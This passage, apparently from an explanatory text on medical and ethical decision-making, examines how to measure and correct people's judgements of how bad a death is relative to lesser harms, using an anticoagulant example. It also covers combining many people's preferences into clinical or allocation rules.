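The formula assumes that the patient takes the health state in the question as his starting point. Set the cost of a death at 1 and the cost of the health state at c. Full health would then be a gain of c, and death would be a loss of the remaining 1 − c. If losses count λ times as much as gains, a patient who is indifferent at a risk of death q satisfies

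w⁺(1 − q) × c = λ × w⁻(q) × (1 − c), which gives c = λ × w⁻(q) / (w⁺(1 − q) + λ × w⁻(q)).

Here w⁻ is the weight for losses given above, and w⁺ is the weight for gains, which uses 0.61 in place of 0.69. The median λ among the 25 students was 2.25. With these values, the correction changes the cost of a death as follows:

| Highest risk of death accepted | Death / lesser harm, at face value | Allowing only for the weight of the risk | With the full correction |
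|---|---|---|---|
| 36% | 2.8 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 5% | 20 | 9.0 | 4.2 |
| 1% | 100 | 25 | 11 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 119 | 53 |

The correction could matter for the man with atrial fibrillation. If he would accept at most a 5% risk of death to avoid a non-disabling event, his answer, taken at face value, clearly favours the anticoagulant. After the full correction, a death is as bad as 4.2 such events, which is right where the decision changes.

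The best evidence for correcting answers is that correction can make two methods agree. Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019), in *QALYs without bias?*, asked 99 students in Rotterdam to value three mild health states by the standard gamble and the time trade-off. They also measured each student's loss aversion, probability weights and feelings about distant years of life. The two methods gave significantly different values, but the differences disappeared after correction.

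But agreement doesn't prove that the corrected values are right. *The Corrective Approach* (Lipman, Brouwer and Attema, 2019) reports values for a state that combines moderate trouble walking with slight pain and slight difficulty in everyday activities. Before correction, this state came out 0.395 times as bad as a death with the time trade-off and 0.294 times as bad with the gamble. After correction, both values were about 0.55, which would make a death only 1.8 times as bad as living with these fairly mild problems. Lipman and colleagues worry that the correction may push every value towards the middle of the scale, in which case the two methods would agree whatever people preferred. They add that many studies apply average parameters to everyone, although people differ a lot in how they weigh losses and probabilities. When they wrote, no country had adopted the correction in its guidelines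 for economic evaluation.

The formula also fails if the patient doesn't take the impaired state as his starting point. In *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory*, Harrison and Swarthout (2016) ran experiments with real money and found that most participants considered only what they would end up with, even when a choice was worded as a loss. Correcting such people's answers for loss aversion would introduce an error. The finding may not apply to medical gambles, though, because a student can subtract a loss from the money the experimenter gave him but has nothing from which to subtract a death.

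Bleichrodt and colleagues recommend their corrected values only when an interviewer can't work through the biases with the respondent in person. A doctor talking to one patient can usually do this. She should ask about risks of at least a few per cent where possible, chain the answers, and use the formula to see whether a plausible correction would change the prescription. If it would, she should ask more questions before relying on either the corrected or the uncorrected value.

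### Reading about a risk and living with it

Doctors learn about many risks by treating patients rather than by reading descriptions like those in a questionnaire. In 2004 Ralph Hertwig and colleagues compared these two ways of learning. Some students read the odds of each gamble, while others pressed buttons on a computer to draw sample outcomes, as many times as they liked, before making one choice that counted. One problem offered a sure loss of 3 units or a 10% chance of losing 32. Of the students who read the odds, 64% chose the sure loss, compared with only 28% of those who had sampled. People gave the rare loss too much weight when they read about it and too little when they learned about it from experience.

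This is partly because people stop sampling early, typically after drawing about 15 outcomes from the two options together. Someone who draws seven from the risky option has a 48% chance of never seeing a loss that occurs 10% of the time. In 2018 Dirk Wulff and colleagues pooled many experiments of this kind and concluded that small samples were the main cause of the gap but not the only one.

This could make a doctor's answers disagree with her prescribing even if her values never change. Suppose she thinks a death is as bad as 1,000 weeks of nausea, but gives a rare death four times the weight it should have when she reads about it and a quarter of that weight when she relies on experience. (These multipliers are invented.) Her questionnaire answers would imply that a death is as bad as 4,000 weeks of nausea, while her prescribing would imply 250. A researcher might conclude that she is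 a hypocrite, even though the disagreement comes from two opposite errors about the same risk.

Experience can also lead doctors to give a rare event too much weight if it happened recently. Ontario physicians, for example, prescribed less warfarin after one of their patients bled. To detect either error, the researcher can ask the doctor how many deaths she would expect in 10,000 patients and compare her answer with the best data. Showing her a simulated run of patients may help with a risk of 1 in 50. For a risk of 1 in 10,000, she would have to watch too many patients, so a single picture of all 10,000 with the death marked is more practical.

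### Records with too few deaths

Even a perfectly rational doctor can't learn a risk from too few patients. If a drug kills 1 patient in 1,000, the chance that 500 treated patients include no deaths is 0.999^500, or 61%. The chance of exactly one death is 30%, and of two or more 9%. The estimated risk is therefore zero, 2 per 1,000, or at least 4 per 1,000, but never the correct 1 per 1,000.

These errors carry over to the inferred cost of a death. Suppose a clinic prescribes the drug to anyone it would spare at least one week of nausea. At the true risk of 1 in 1,000, the clinic acts as if a death is as bad as 1,000 weeks of nausea. A researcher who estimates the risk from the clinic's 500 records will infer 500 weeks if one patient died and 250 if two did. If nobody died, the calculation divides by zero, and any cost of a death, however large, would fit the clinic's behaviour.

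A confidence interval helps researchers avoid reading too much into a sample with no deaths. If none of 500 patients died, the risk is probably below 0.6%, so the clinic counts a death as at least as bad as 167 weeks of nausea, but that lower limit is not very useful. If the risk is actually 0.1%, a researcher needs about 3,000 patients for a 95% chance of seeing at least one death, and about 100,000 to estimate the risk to within roughly 20%.

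Few clinics have that many patients, but the researcher can split the risk into more common steps. If 2% of patients on the drug have a major bleed and 5% of those bleeds are fatal, the risk of death is 0.02 × 0.05, or 1 in 1,000. Among 500 patients, about ten will have a major bleed, which is enough to estimate the 2% roughly, and a national register can supply the 5%. This assumes the clinic's bleeds are about as deadly as those in the register, but the result is much better than an estimate of zero.

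### Answers that ignore the size of the risk

If each death is equally bad, people should accept twice as much of a lesser harm to prevent two deaths as to prevent one, but often they don't. In a study published in the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people what their household would pay to stop birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average was $80 when the ponds killed 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. Respondents may have pictured one oily bird and based their answers on how it made them feel, or they may have doubted that their money would save so many. The British researchers valuing road safety found a similar problem when they asked about small risks to people.

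Suppose the man with atrial fibrillation would accept at most six extra non-disabling events per 100 patients, whether that prevented one death per 100 or two. His first answer implies that a death is as bad as six events, and his second that it is as bad as three. The anticoagulant is the better choice for him if a death is more than 4.2 times as bad as an event, so the doctor's decision would depend on which version of the question she asked.

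Suppose the amount of lesser harm that people accept is proportional to r^a, where r is the reduction in the risk of death. The inferred cost of a death is that amount divided by r, so it is proportional to r^(a − 1) and is constant only if a is 1. If a is 0.5, asking about a risk reduction one hundred times smaller makes the inferred cost ten times as large.

To detect this, researchers should ask different people about different sizes of risk. A person who sees both versions may double his answer when the risk doubles, just to look consistent, even though he would have given the same answer to either question alone. Pictures can help. Phaedra Corso, James Hammitt and John Graham reported in 2001 that when people were shown no picture, the amounts they gave were not sensitive to the size of a cut in the risk of dying in a car crash. When people saw the risk as marked dots in a large array,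 the amounts rose roughly in proportion to the size of the cut. If the answers still don't rise in proportion, the researcher should rely on questions about risks as large as those in the real decision, and not extrapolate to much larger or smaller ones.

### Deaths or survivors

People can choose differently when told that 10 of 100 patients die than when told that 90 survive. In 1982 Barbara McNeil and colleagues asked patients, physicians and students to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. With surgery, 90 of 100 patients survive the treatment, 68 are alive after one year and 34 after five. With radiation, all 100 survive the treatment, 77 are alive after one year and 22 after five. When the figures were given as survivors, 18% chose radiation, compared with 44% when they were given as deaths.

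We can use the deaths within five years to work out how bad each choice implies an immediate death is. Surgery leads to 10 immediate deaths and 56 later ones, while radiation leads to 78 later ones. Choosing radiation therefore avoids 10 immediate deaths but adds 78 − 56 = 22 later ones. If we ignore exactly when the later deaths happen, someone who chooses radiation treats an immediate death as more than 22 / 10 = 2.2 times as bad as a later one. More than twice as many people appeared to hold this view when they read about deaths, although the treatments were the same.

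Researchers can measure the effect by giving each wording to half of the respondents. An interviewer with one patient should use both wordings in one sentence: "Of 1,000 patients, 3 die and 997 survive." If the patient changes his answer when she stresses one half, she has no reason to treat either answer as the true one. She should record both and ask him what he had overlooked.

### Harm by acting and harm by omitting

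People often mind a death caused by a treatment more than a death from the disease it would have prevented. In 1990 Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron asked people to imagine a disease that kills 10 in every 10,000 children and a vaccine that prevents it but can also kill. They asked for the highest risk of death from the vaccine that people would accept. Many gave a figure well below 10 in 10,000, and some would accept no risk. A parent whose limit is 5 in 10,000 treats a death from the vaccine as twice as bad as a death from the disease.

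Psychologists call this omission bias. In 2003, Terry Connolly and Jochen Reb argued that flaws in earlier questions had made reluctance to vaccinate look more common than it was. In their own study, a clear majority of students and other adults chose to vaccinate when the vaccine and the disease were equally risky. Connolly and Reb linked people's choices to the regret they expected to feel after a bad outcome, rather than to any general preference for doing nothing. They also argued that such a preference, even if it were common, would not necessarily be a bias.

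Some people call it a bias to treat a death caused by acting as worse than one caused by not acting, since the victim dies in both cases. A parent who refuses a vaccine with a 6 in 10,000 risk of death leaves the child with a risk of 10 in 10,000, and the child would presumably prefer the lower risk. But much of ordinary morality and law treats killing as worse than letting die. A doctor also has a special duty not to injure a patient who trusts her, and she may be more certain that her drug caused a death than that it would have prevented one.

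There is a stronger case for calling it a bias to weigh harm from a drug more heavily than harm from the disease when the same patient bears both risks and agrees to the treatment. The extra weight is meant to protect him, but here it raises his chance of dying. Treating the two harms differently is easier to justify when a treatment kills some people to save others, because those who die may have had little to gain.

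A doctor who wants to keep the distinction should state it as a separate number that others can see. Suppose the anticoagulant prevents 1.3 deaths from stroke per 100 patients like the man and causes 0.3 fatal bleeds, for a net saving of one death. If a death the drug causes counts m times as much as one it prevents, the harm prevented is 1.3 − 0.3m + 0.915 death-equivalents, where the 0.915 comes from disabilities. She should prescribe the drug if this exceeds the 1.44 from non-disabling events, which it does when m is below about 2.6. If she also multiplies the non-disabling events by m, because the drug causes those too, the limit falls to about 1.27. Counting all the harm she causes 30% more heavily would then lead her to withhold a drug that lowers his risk of death.

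To find m, an interviewer can ask the doctor the same question twice with the same probabilities, once with the death as a side effect of treatment and once with the death as a result of going untreated. The interviewer can then ask what the doctor would want as the patient. If the extra weight disappears, it probably reflected fear of blame or regret. If it stays, the doctor may believe that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one.

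### Answers that change within two weeks

All these checks assume that people have a preference to measure. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), presented at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence in 2026, tested how long moral choices last. Participants chose which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including the years of life a transplant would add, time on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes.

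The researchers invited people to five sessions, up to three days apart, and analysed the answers of the 404 who passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions. Each session had 60 comparisons. Six of these came up twice in every session, with the patients and features in a new order each time so that people would not recognise the repeats.

On average, 6 to 20% of a person's answers to a repeated comparison differed from that person's most common answer. The rate was lowest when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient and higher when the features were evenly divided. Someone who tossed a coin every time would differ from their own most common answer about 34% of the time over six showings and 38% over ten, so the rate on the harder comparisons was more than half what guessing would produce.

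Keswani and colleagues also fitted a separate decision model to each person's answers in each session. The longer the time between two sessions, the less the same person's models agreed, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). Some disagreement is inevitable when eight weights are estimated from only 60 answers, but that alone would not make the disagreement grow with the time between sessions.

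The researchers then split participants at the median on two measures, the stability of their answers and of their models. The 147 people who were stable on both relied on fewer features over time. The 153 who were unstable on both kept using many features but changed how much weight they gave each one. Software trained on each person's own choices had an error rate up to 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group than for the stable group, and the unstable group's error rate usually grew as the training answers got older. A median split labels about half of any sample unstable, so the group sizes are not evidence that half of all people have unstable morals.

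The participants were not kidney specialists, and no real patient's treatment depended on their answers. They were also choosing between two people, whereas the man with atrial fibrillation is weighing risks to himself. He might have firmer views about his own life, or the question might be as new to him as it was to them.

### Noise, learning or no settled preference

The stable participants who came to use fewer features might have been tired, or they might have worked out what mattered to them. Keswani and colleagues accept that choices alone can't show which, and they call for methods that also collect people's reasons. The interviewer should average the answers if the change is noise, but use the later ones if the respondent has learned something. If the respondent has no settled preference, an average would describe a view he has never held.

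The pattern of answers offers some clues. Suppose an interviewer asks three patients, a week apart, how many non-disabling events are as bad as a death:

- Ana says 40, 90 and 60. Her answers move up and down, and she can't explain the differences. The geometric mean, 60, is a reasonable estimate.
- Ben says 20, 65 and 70. After the first session, he realised that he had been picturing a painless death in old age. His later answers are better evidence of what he thinks.
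- Carla says 10, 200 and 30, and has a good reason each time. Her interviewer should record a range of 10 to 200.

All three should take a drug with the man's figures, because every answer is above the flip point of 4.2. Instability in the answers matters only when they fall on both sides of that point.

Three answers are too few to be sure of any pattern, and people can invent a reason for a change that was really a slip. Asking for reasons is still worthwhile, because the interviewer can check them. Ben's account would be more convincing if he gave similar answers after she described the death in full.

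### A sequence of checks

The checks below run from the quickest to the most demanding:

1. **Dominance.** Offer two treatments, one of which is better in every respect, as the East Asian survey did. Tversky and Kahneman programmed a computer to reject contradictory answers, such as accepting a smaller sum after refusing a larger one, and to show the question again. If someone picks the worse treatment, explaining the question again is better than dropping the person, and it costs only a minute.
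2. **Repetition.** Ask an earlier question again, preferably on another day and with the options in a different order. Some change is normal. Even in the carefully run money experiment, the correlation between students' answers to the same gamble in successive sessions averaged only 0.55. If the answers keep changing, ask why before calculating anything.
3. **Size of the risk.** Double or halve the risk of death. The amount of lesser harm the person accepts should change in proportion. If it doesn't, the cost of a death applies only to risks of about the size in the question.
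4. **A second method.** Follow a standard gamble with a time trade-off or a comparison of two sets of results for 10,000 patients. Choose a method with different weaknesses, since two gambles with tiny risks may agree only because both are wrong in the same way.
5. **Implications.** Tell the person what the answers imply, in both directions: "By your answers, you would take a drug that prevents one death and causes five bleeds, but not one that prevents one death and causes seven. Is that right?" Record the original answer as well as any revision, because some people will change their minds to please the interviewer.

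A respondent who fails the third or fourth check may be rational but unwilling to trade a death against lesser harms at all, so the interviewer should ask about this before treating the answers as mistakes.

### When two methods disagree tenfold

Suppose a patient's answers to a standard gamble imply that a death is as bad as 100 non-disabling events, but his choices between treatments imply that it is as bad as 10. There is no reason to use the average, 55, because neither method produced it and the patient has never endorsed it.

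The doctor should first check whether the disagreement affects the prescription. For the man with atrial fibrillation it doesn't, because both ratios are above the flip point of 4.2. But if another patient has a third of his risks of death and disability, and the drug cuts those risks by the same proportion and still causes eight non-disabling events per 100 patients, the flip point rises to 8 / (1.915 / 3), or about 12.5. A ratio of 100 then favours prescribing the drug, while a ratio of 10 favours withholding it.

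Next she should check whether the two questions differed. One may have described a minor bleed and the other a haemorrhage that needs a transfusion, or one may have given risks per year and the other over three years. If the questions match, she can estimate how much of the gap the known errors would explain. The full correction for probability weighting and loss aversion reduces the gamble's 100 to 11, close to the 10 from the choices. This suggests that the lower figure is nearer the truth, but the correction is doubtful at a 1% risk, and choice surveys can give too low a figure for a death if people ignore the size of the risks.

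At this point more ratios are unlikely to help. The doctor can ask the patient about the decision itself, with numbers large enough to picture: "Of 300 people like you, this drug would prevent one death and three disabilities, and it would cause 24 bleeds or other events that leave no disability. The other people would have the same result either way. Would you take it?" She should tell him that some of his earlier answers favored taking the drug and others favored declining it, and give him time to think. If he still can't decide, more calculation won't settle the question, and either choice is reasonable. A clinic writing a rule for many such patients can't have this conversation with each of them in advance, so it should treat every ratio from 10 to 100 as possible and mark patients for a discussion with their doctor if their prescription would change within that range.

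## Whose answers count and how to combine them

The range of ratios a clinic has to work with depends on whom it asks. *Japanese Patients’ and Physicians’ Preferences for Anticoagulant Use in Atrial Fibrillation* (Okumura, Inoue and colleagues, 2015) reports a discrete choice experiment with 152 patients and 164 physicians. Based on their choices, a disabling stroke was 16 times as bad as a non-major bleed (roughly, one that needs medical attention but isn't dangerous) for patients, and 2.7 times as bad for physicians. Patients considered the stroke 2.6 times as bad as a major bleed outside the skull, while physicians considered the two equally bad.

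A gap this large can change a prescription. Suppose we keep severe disability at 0.36 of a death and split the eight extra bleeds that the anticoagulant would cause into major and non-major. The table shows the drug's harm in death-equivalents per 100 patients like the man with atrial fibrillation.

| | Patients' ratios | Physicians' ratios |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a major bleed (death = 1) | 0.138 | 0.360 |
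| Cost of a non-major bleed | 0.023 | 0.133 |
| Harm if 3 of the 8 bleeds are major | 0.53 | 1.75 |
| Harm if 4 of the 8 bleeds are major | 0.64 | 1.97 |

The drug prevents 1.915 death-equivalents. It is clearly worthwhile with the patients' ratios, but with the physicians' ratios it stops being worthwhile if it causes four major bleeds. Okumura's co-authors included employees of Janssen and Bayer, which sell the anticoagulant rivaroxaban and would gain if doctors worried less about bleeding.

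An older Canadian study found a gap in the same direction. In *Differences between perspectives of physicians and patients on anticoagulation*, Devereaux, Anderson and colleagues (2001) interviewed 63 physicians and 61 patients whose heart disease put them at high risk of atrial fibrillation. This is the study in which patients would accept an average of 17.4 extra bleeds to prevent eight strokes, and physicians 10.3. The researchers also asked how few strokes warfarin could prevent and still be worth taking if it caused two extra severe bleeds per 100 patients over two years. Preventing one stroke was enough for 74% of patients but only 38% of physicians. So about three-quarters of the patients treated a stroke as at least twice as bad as a severe bleed. Most of the physicians either put it lower than that or had other reasons to dislike warfarin, such as the regular blood tests.

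The averages hide a lot of disagreement within each group. Answers to the question about bleeds ran from 1 to 22 among both patients and physicians, and the standard deviations (7.1 and 6.1) were about as large as the gap between the two averages. In 2015, Alonso‐Coello, Montori and colleagues reported interviews with another 96 outpatients and 96 physicians in *Values and preferences for oral antithrombotic therapy in patients with atrial fibrillation*. They concluded that values vary widely in both groups and that a doctor and her patient will often disagree.

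Some of the Canadian gap may come from how the researchers ran the interviews. In a commentary printed with the study, Tom Fahey points out that one person interviewed all the patients and another all the physicians, and that the patients' interviews lasted much longer. None of the patients had had a stroke or a severe bleed, so they judged both from descriptions.

### Why the surveys give different ratios

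In Wang and colleagues' survey of patients in East Asia, a severe disability was only twice as bad as a non-disabling event. For the Japanese patients, a disabling stroke was 16 times as bad as a non-major bleed and 2.6 times as bad as a major bleed. Much of the difference could come from definitions, because Wang and colleagues' non-disabling events include some that are worse than a non-major bleed. If a non-major bleed counts as 1, a major bleed counts as 16 / 2.6, or about 6.2. If a quarter of the events that people pictured were major bleeds and the rest were non-major, the average event would count as 2.3 and the ratio would fall from 16 to 7. The ratio would be 4.5 if half were major bleeds and 2.6 if all were.

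Bleeds alone therefore can't bring the ratio down to 2, but people may think a non-disabling heart attack is worse than a major bleed, and the difference between 2.6 and 2 is within the uncertainty of Wang and colleagues' weights. This explanation is weak because it requires respondents to have pictured mostly the worst events in the category, although minor bleeds are more common. The surveys also covered different periods, one year in Japan and three in East Asia. Wang and colleagues cite a ratio of 2.2 for Japanese patients, which suggests that 16 may be unusually high. A clinic that borrows a ratio from a survey should at least check that the survey described the kind of bleed its drug causes.

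### Who should answer

The man with atrial fibrillation has the strongest claim to supply the number, because he would be the one to have the stroke or the bleed. But he may know little about either, and his answer may change within a week. The interviews with patients in Nova Scotia took 64 minutes on average, including consent and a memory test, far longer than an ordinary appointment. Other patients are unconscious or too confused to answer.

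A survey of patients can supply a starting value in those cases, but the result depends on which patients it includes. People who already take a drug may have talked themselves into approving of it, so Devereaux and colleagues excluded anyone who had used warfarin. This also excluded everyone who knew what taking it was like. An average for similar patients may be no better than an average for all patients. Devereaux and colleagues found no link between patients' answers and their age, sex, income or education, although with 61 patients they could have detected only a strong one.

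Doctors have seen many strokes and bleeds and know what tends to follow. In Nova Scotia, doctors who had treated more patients with atrial fibrillation accepted more bleeding, which brought them closer to the patients' view. But doctors don't have to live with the outcome, and their answers may partly reflect a fear of blame.

What doctors want for themselves can also differ from what they provide. Anstey, Mitchell and colleagues (2021), in *Intensive care doctors and nurses personal preferences for Intensive Care*, asked 233 doctors and 747 nurses in Australia when they would want treatment to stop. In 23% of the doctors' responses and 27% of the nurses', they would have refused further treatment themselves but expected their unit to continue it for a similar patient. Staff also reacted more strongly than the public to a poor prognosis. Raising the risk of ending up in residential care from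 20% to 80% multiplied the odds of choosing to stop by 6.1 among staff and 2.1 among the public. Raising the risk of death by the same amount multiplied the staff's odds by only 1.9. Staff may understand life after intensive care better than the public, or they may be too pessimistic because they rarely see the patients who recover. In either case, doctors who rely on their own values instead of the patient's will sometimes stop treatment the patient would have wanted.

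The public has a claim to be asked because anyone may become a patient and, in many countries, taxpayers fund the treatment. For these reasons, health economists often take the weights for quality-adjusted life years from surveys of the public. But people who have never had a disability tend to rate it as worse than people who live with it do. The public's weights could therefore make the anticoagulant look more valuable than the weights of people who have had a stroke would.

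An insurer or a health ministry can fairly decide how much to spend on a drug, since the money could have paid for something else, but it has no similar claim to decide how bad a bleed is compared with a death. If it counted only its own costs, it might prefer a death to a severe disability, because a death ends its payments while a disability requires years of care.

For a prescription, these claims are mostly compatible. The payer decides which drugs it can afford, and the doctor supplies the risks and describes the outcomes. A survey of patients provides a starting ratio, and the patient replaces it with his own if he can.

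### Three answers and several averages

Suppose a clinic needs one number for how many bleeds are as bad as a death, and three patients answer 10, 50 and 5,000. The mean is 1,687 and the median is 50. The geometric mean, which is the cube root of the three answers multiplied together, is 136.

The choice between these averages can decide what the clinic prescribes. Suppose a drug reduces bleeding but occasionally causes a fatal clot, preventing 100 bleeds for every death it causes. It is worthwhile only if a death is less bad than 100 bleeds. Two of the three patients would take it. The clinic would prescribe it if it used the median, but not if it used the mean or the geometric mean.

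The mean gives the most influence to whoever names the largest number. If the third patient had said 50,000 instead of 5,000, the mean would have been 16,687, so one person can control the result by exaggerating. The mean also depends on whether the researcher records a death as a number of bleeds or a bleed as a fraction of a death. Recorded as fractions, the same three answers are 0.1, 0.02 and 0.0002. Their mean is 0.04, which makes a death as bad as 25 bleeds instead of 1,687, because the patient who said 10 now has the most influence.

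The median is the same whichever way she records the answers, and for a yes-or-no prescription it always leads to the choice that the majority's answers favor. But it doesn't reflect how strongly the minority disagrees, so it would be 50 whether the third patient said 60 or six million. With the geometric mean, a minority with an extreme view can move the result but can't easily determine it. An answer of 50,000 instead of 5,000 raises it from 136 to 292, and the effect shrinks as more people answer.

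A fourth patient may refuse any trade because she puts preventing deaths above everything else. An infinite answer would make the mean and the geometric mean infinite too. The researcher might enter a large number for her instead, but that choice would determine much of the result. Entering 10,000 gives a geometric mean of 398, and entering one million gives 1,257. The researcher can find the median knowing only that her answer is above the others. The median could then be any value from 50 to 5,000, which fairly describes a group divided two against two over the drug.

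Averaging disadvantages minorities more when people weigh several outcomes. Researchers can fit a set of weights to each person's choices and then average the weights. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) proposes this method for the Moral Machine, a website where people choose whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare, and draws on answers from 1.3 million people. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer and Heidari, 2023) shows that under this method a minority wins less than its proportionate share of disputes, and that its share falls as the minority and majority move further apart.

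For example, suppose 30% of respondents care only about deaths and 70% only about disabilities, and the treatments they compare differ in both by random amounts of similar size. When the two groups disagree about a pair of treatments, averaging everyone's weights selects the minority's preferred treatment about 26% of the time. If people misreport their weights to get their way, the results may never settle. Feffer and Heidari find that whenever the results do settle, the majority gets its preferred treatment in every disagreement.

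*Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) proposes keeping each person's model separate and using each model to cast a vote on every decision. Over many decisions, a suitable voting rule could settle about 30% of disputes in favor of a group that makes up 30% of the people. This would be a reasonable way to share out a budget but a strange way to prescribe, because other people's values would determine whether some patients got a drug.

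Patients' answers don't need to be averaged when each patient can decide for himself. The patients who said 10 and 50 take the drug that prevents bleeds, and the one who said 5,000 declines it. Asking a patient for his own value is worth the time when the risks and benefits fall on him alone and plausible answers lie on both sides of the flip point. For the man with atrial fibrillation, all three answers are above 4.2, so the doctor could use any of them and still choose the anticoagulant. A clinic needs a shared value for patients who can't answer, for the default setting in its software, and for decisions that affect everyone, such as which drugs to stock.

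### Turning judgements into rules

A patient's own values can't settle who gets a scarce kidney, because giving it to one person withholds it from another. So researchers who want to combine many people's moral judgements into one rule often use kidney allocation as a test case.

Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, studied kidney exchanges, where patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. They asked 100 people online which features of a patient an allocation policy ought and ought not to consider. Age, health-related behaviour and general health were the most popular. The researchers then described eight imaginary patients, who were 30 or 70 years old, had one drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major illness or skin cancer in remission. Another 289 people chose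 between the two patients in each of the 28 possible pairs.

The researchers used a standard formula, the Bradley-Terry model, to turn these choices into a score for each patient:

probability of choosing patient A over patient B = score of A / (score of A + score of B).

The 30-year-old who rarely drank and had no cancer scored 1, and a patient who differed only in having had cancer scored 0.236. The model therefore predicts that people will choose the first patient 1 / 1.236, or 81%, of the time. The scores measure how widely people agree, not how much they think is at stake. If every respondent thought saving the first patient was only slightly more important, the ratio of the scores would still be enormous. So, as Freedman and colleagues point out, the scores don't mean that saving the first patient is 4.2 times as important. To measure the cost of a death, a survey has to vary the amounts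 on each side, as choice experiments do.

Freedman and colleagues had not asked anyone to choose between different numbers of patients, so they used the scores only to break ties. Their algorithm finds the largest possible number of transplants and then picks the set of that size with the highest total score. In simulations, about 62% of patients found a match whether or not the algorithm used the scores. When it did, the highest-ranked patients found a match nearly twice as often as the lowest-ranked. Most of the difference was among pairs whose blood types made them hard to match. Evenly spaced scores in the same order gave almost the same results.

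The method lost a lot of information by reducing age to two values, dropping features that fewer people had thought to mention, such as having dependants, and merging 289 people into one set of scores. People who thought age irrelevant could therefore only pull the scores for young and old a little closer together. The researchers advise against using the scores in a real exchange, and want patients, donors and hospital staff to help set any that are used.

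*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes a project that included people affected by the rule. A charity in Pittsburgh, 412 Food Rescue, needed an algorithm to decide which organisations should receive surplus food. Its staff usually chose whatever was convenient, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. The researchers recruited 23 participants from the staff, donors, volunteer drivers and recipient organisations. Participants compared pairs of possible recipients that differed in features such as distance and local poverty, and a computer used their choices to estimate how much weight each participant gave to each feature. Participants could also write down their own scores for each feature, then choose whichever of the two models represented them better.

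For each donation, every participant's model ranks all possible recipients, and a method called the Borda count combines the rankings. With three options, first place earns two points, second place one and third place none. In tests on past donations, the combined rule shared food more fairly than the staff had, without making deliveries less efficient.

The Borda count can favour a compromise over the majority's first choice. Suppose five patients rank a full dose, a half dose and no drug. Three prefer the full dose, then the half dose, then no drug. The other two prefer the half dose, then no drug, then the full dose. The half dose wins with seven points to the full dose's six. If the clinic removes "no drug" from the list, the full dose wins by three votes to two, even though no patient has changed their mind or had ranked "no drug" first. Whoever writes the list of options can therefore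 influence the result. The count also ignores how much better one option is than the next.

The people who eat the food had no models of their own. Staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them because, as Lee and colleagues explain, these clients knew little about how the service worked and the charity had no contact details for them. Eight of the 23 participants also dropped out after the first few sessions. A clinic that let only its keenest patients set a prescribing rule would similarly leave out the other patients' answers.

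Interviews can reveal some of what such models leave out. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, asked 20 Americans which features should matter in allocating kidneys, then asked them to choose between three pairs of patients and explain their reasoning. One participant ignored the difference between one dependent child and two, because losing a parent causes enormous suffering either way. Another considered dependants only when both patients would gain a similar number of years. Some thought time on the waiting list mattered only once it approached five years, when death on dialysis becomes more likely. Half of the participants used thresholds or similar rules, which a weighted sum can't represent. Many said assigning weights was closest to what they had done, but could say only which features mattered more, not how much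 more.

A patient could think about a prescription in the same way. He might ignore any risk of death below 1 in 10,000 and refuse any above 1 in 100, so no single cost of a death would describe his choices. The interviews recorded participants' reasons but produced no rule, because three comparisons per person are too few to estimate weights. Keswani and colleagues suggest adding short interviews to larger surveys, and building models that apply a person's rules first and use weights only when the rules don't decide.

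### What people want and what is right

A survey can show that people would give a kidney to a 30-year-old before a 70-year-old, but not whether they are right to. If most respondents thought a disabled patient's death less bad than other deaths, a clinic should not prescribe on that basis, however precisely researchers had measured the opinion. Freedman and colleagues tried to filter out unacceptable features by first asking respondents which ones ought to count, and then how much. But this filter also relied on popular opinion. A patient's criminal record passed it, with nine mentions for counting it and four against, and was dropped only because other features were more popular.

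When a patient decides for himself, his consent is a good answer to this objection. The man's willingness to risk bleeds to avoid a stroke gives his doctor permission to act on his view, because the risks are his, even though it doesn't prove that strokes are worse. But a doctor who relies on the average answer of 152 patients in Japan without asking him doesn't have his consent, because that average is at best a guess about what he would agree to.

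Defenders of a rule that binds everyone can appeal to democratic authority, because people who lose a fair vote have some reason to accept the result even if they think it is mistaken. Lee and colleagues make a similar case for letting a community design its own algorithm. But a few hundred paid respondents are not an electorate, and they never have to defend their answers to the people who will live with the rule. *What If I Don’t Like Any Of The Choices?* (2020) argues that adding up individual preferences is not enough for democratic control of an algorithm. One reason is that respondents can choose only between the options they are given. A patient asked to weigh strokes against bleeds cannot answer that the clinic should buy a drug that causes fewer of both.

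Keswani and colleagues suggest learning from citizens' assemblies, in which selected members of the public discuss a question at length and try to agree on a policy. An assembly on anticoagulants could hear from people who have had a stroke or a bleed, and could ask for options that nobody had offered. It would cost far more than a questionnaire, so it makes sense for a national guideline but not for one clinic.

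A third defence relies on reflection. People reach what philosophers call "reflective equilibrium" by adjusting their general principles and particular judgements until they fit together. To help participants get there, Lee and colleagues had them alternate between comparing cases and writing rules. In the kidney interviews, four of the 20 participants changed their minds while reasoning aloud about which features mattered. Answers that survive this reflection deserve more weight than first reactions, but a person can reflect carefully and still hold views that are consistent but unfair.

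Without surveys, each doctor would still prescribe by her own preferences, and in Nova Scotia the most bleeds that a doctor would accept to prevent eight strokes ranged from 1 to 22. A clinic can instead use a survey but limit what it decides. It can rule out in advance any answer that counts a death as less bad because of the patient's race or disability, use the survey only to compare one outcome with another, and publish the ratio it adopts so that patients can challenge it.

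## Putting the cost into an automated decision

Once a clinic has adopted a ratio, someone has to write it into the software that recommends the drug. The software can recommend treatment above a threshold, add a penalty for each expected death to the total it minimises, or prevent as much harm as possible without exceeding a cap on deaths.

### Thresholds and penalties

If a death is as bad as 5.6 non-disabling events, the anticoagulant is worthwhile for anyone whose risk is at least about three-quarters that of the man with atrial fibrillation. A programmer can enter that threshold directly, or enter the cost of each outcome and have the software calculate the expected loss of each treatment. For this drug, both methods lead to the same recommendations.

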